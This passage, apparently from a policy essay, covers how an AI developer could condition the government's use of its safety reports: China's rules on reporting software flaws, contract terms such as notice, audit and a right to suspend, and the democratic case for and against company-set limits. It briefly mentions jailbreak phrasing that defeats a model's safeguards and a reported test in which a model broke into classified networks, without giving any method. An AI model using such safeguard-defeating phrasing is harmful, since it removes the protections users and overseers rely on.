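Officials within the administration may also disagree with each other. In September a senior Pentagon official had to reaffirm the ban on Anthropic after comments by the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick. *Top Pentagon official reaffirms Anthropic blacklist despite Lutnick comments* (Curi, 2026) described the administration as "not entirely aligned". A developer in trouble with one department can seek support from another, which is roughly how Anthropic gained the NSA as a customer.

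Legislators can learn about classified programmes that are kept from the public, but they may get the facts wrong. In June Senator Mark Warner said the NSA's director had told him that Mythos "broke into almost all of our classified systems" within hours. According to an American official cited by The Economist's defence editor, Warner had misunderstood an authorised test of internal networks. All this leverage depends on the developer being free to speak, so a nondisclosure order removes most of it. Such an order prevented Cloudflare from correcting a congressional staff member who was wrong about the law.

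### Moving to another country

US agencies can still reach a developer that leaves the United States. Section 702 and Executive Order 12333 restrict the surveillance of American companies, and a company that reincorporates abroad and moves its servers there could lose that protection. The NSA could then target the developer and collect its safety reports without serving any order on it. A supply chain law that Congress wrote with foreign suppliers in mind would also apply more naturally to the company. Anthropic stressed in its motion, as quoted by CCIA, that it was an American company "without ties to foreign adversaries".

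Leaving might be impossible in practice. A model that foreign engineers run in another country is an export, and the June order shows how quickly the Commerce Department can bar foreigners from access. The developer would also still need American chips, cloud companies and customers. Moving would not free it from foreign surveillance law either, because the British and Australian powers apply to companies that serve people in those countries, wherever the company is based.

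A developer has far less leverage in China than in the United States or Britain. Article 7 of China's National Intelligence Law of 2017 requires all organisations and citizens to support, assist and cooperate with state intelligence work in accordance with the law, and to keep what they learn about it secret. Article 14 lets the intelligence agencies request that help. A company may complain about abuses to a higher authority, but the law does not provide an independent judge who could narrow a demand, as the surveillance court in Washington or the tribunal in London can. Lawyers for Huawei have argued that the law does not oblige a company to plant back doors. They can point to Article 8, which tells the agencies to respect the lawful rights of organisations, but a company would find that hard to rely on without a court in which to test it.

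Chinese regulations in force since September 1, 2021 require the maker of a network product to report a software flaw in it to the industry ministry within two days of learning about it. Researchers generally may not publish a flaw before the maker has a fix, and nobody may give unpublished details to a foreign organisation or individual other than the product's maker.

In November 2021 an Alibaba Cloud engineer found a severe flaw in Log4j, a free logging tool used by programmers worldwide, and reported it to the American foundation that maintains the tool. The ministry suspended a cybersecurity partnership with Alibaba Cloud for six months, reportedly because the company had not promptly told the ministry as well. In 2023 researchers at the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, traced how reports submitted under the rules could reach the Ministry of State Security, China's main civilian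 spy agency. The system was designed to allow this, though that does not prove that spies have used any particular report.

If the developer in the router example were based in Shanghai, it could send the steps to the router's manufacturer, but not to an American or British testing body until the flaw was public. A manufacturer in China would then have two days to tell the ministry. The phrasing that defeats the model's own safeguards might also be reportable if officials regarded the model as a network product and the phrasing as a security flaw. The words "for defensive use only" would not be binding. American developers report such flaws voluntarily and can tell the manufacturer first.

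### Contract terms that make an override harder

Courts usually remedy a broken promise with money, so the most useful terms expose a breach or take effect without a judge. Secrecy can obstruct these terms. A nondisclosure order can stop the developer from telling its customers about a demand, and classification can stop an agency from telling the developer what it has done with a report.

| Term | Could a government accept it? | What secrecy does to it |
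|---|---|---|
| Notice of demands | Yes, if the law allows notice in that case | Defeats it while the ban lasts |
| Named recipients and uses | Yes, for a narrow report | The duty survives, but a breach is easier to hide |
| Audit | Yes, by an inspector general or a cleared outsider | The auditor can look but may be unable to tell the developer |
| Deletion | In part | The developer cannot check |
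| Right to suspend | For updates and new reports, rarely during an operation | The developer may not know it has a reason to suspend |
| Agreed damages | If modest and capped | The developer may never learn that money is due |

**Notice** should cover requests from other agencies as well as courts. A workable clause would require the testing body to tell the developer about any request for the report within five working days or, if the law forbids this, within five days after the ban ends. It should also require the testing body to show the requesting agency the purpose limit. This second duty takes the government almost no effort, and the testing body can meet it even when the request is completely secret, because only officials are involved.

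A list of recipients should name both offices and permitted uses. A list of offices alone stops working when a reorganisation moves the staff. If the list gives only uses, people can keep passing the report on until nobody remembers the conditions. The developer should require any contractor that runs its model to accept the same list.

Public records law can conflict with a promise to delete information. Federal agencies may destroy records only under schedules that the National Archives approves, so an official who promises to erase a report next month may be promising something illegal. The agency could more safely agree to return the attack steps after testing, keep only the conclusion, and make no working copies. The developer is better off removing customers' names from the user logs before sending them.

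A **right to suspend** has to be explicit. GSA's standard terms have long barred sellers from cutting off the government over an alleged breach and required them to bring a claim instead. Michael's complaint about having to call Anthropic during an operation shows that the military will not accept depending on the developer at such a moment. It might accept a clause that lets the developer withhold the next version or safety report while the current system keeps running.

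That right becomes more useful if the developer ties it to a regular certificate. Every three months, a named official would confirm in writing that the agency had used the report only as agreed. If the certificate did not arrive, the developer could stop sending new findings without proving a breach or seeing anything classified. Officials who knowingly sign a false statement risk prosecution, so many would rather not sign one. The government might refuse the clause for intelligence agencies, arguing that a missing certificate would itself reveal a secret operation, but a civilian testing body has less reason to refuse it.

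**Agreed damages** are the least promising of these terms, because a court will enforce only a reasonable forecast of the loss. The developer could instead quote two prices, a low one for defensive use and a much higher one for anything else. This would give a judge a figure to award, but it would also come close to offering the forbidden use for sale, which a developer that objects on principle won't want to do.

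### Should companies set these limits at all?

Hegseth wrote that the president and the American people would decide the future of the armed forces, "not unelected tech executives". There is a serious argument for this view. Voters can remove a government that misuses surveillance, but they cannot remove a company's chief executive. A company also sees only part of the military situation and has its own commercial interests. If every supplier wrote its own rules of war, the orders an officer could lawfully give would depend on which model was installed. The official who spoke to Axios in February made a more practical argument, that terms such as mass surveillance have a large grey area and someone has to decide what falls inside it.

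A developer that declines to sell to the government is not governing anyone. The Pentagon remained free to buy from OpenAI, and did. When a signed contract includes a limit, officials with the authority to accept that limit have agreed to it on the government's behalf, so holding the government to it takes nothing away from voters.

Which part of the elected government decides also matters. Rozenshtein argues that Congress should set the rules for military AI, rather than the Pentagon or Anthropic. Congress never voted on Hegseth's "any lawful use" policy, which was a memorandum. When officials act under a secret order or a classified transfer, voters can't judge what they have done. A purpose limit can at least keep the question open until a legislature decides. If Congress then decided against the limit, a developer that took the democratic argument seriously would have to drop it or leave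 the business.

These answers weaken as a company becomes harder to replace. If one developer had the only model that could protect a country's power grid, its refusal would be much more like a veto. The answers are also weaker for moral judgements than for technical ones. Amodei told the Pentagon that his proposed limits came from "our understanding of how these particular models behave". A manufacturer that says its product is not reliable enough to choose whom to kill is giving advice that an elected government needs, but it has no comparable expertise in whether a particular war is just.

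The democratic argument favours sharing safety findings with conditions over withholding them. Legislators cannot write sensible rules about a danger they don't know about. A developer that withholds a finding because it distrusts one agency also keeps it from the people who could restrain that agency.
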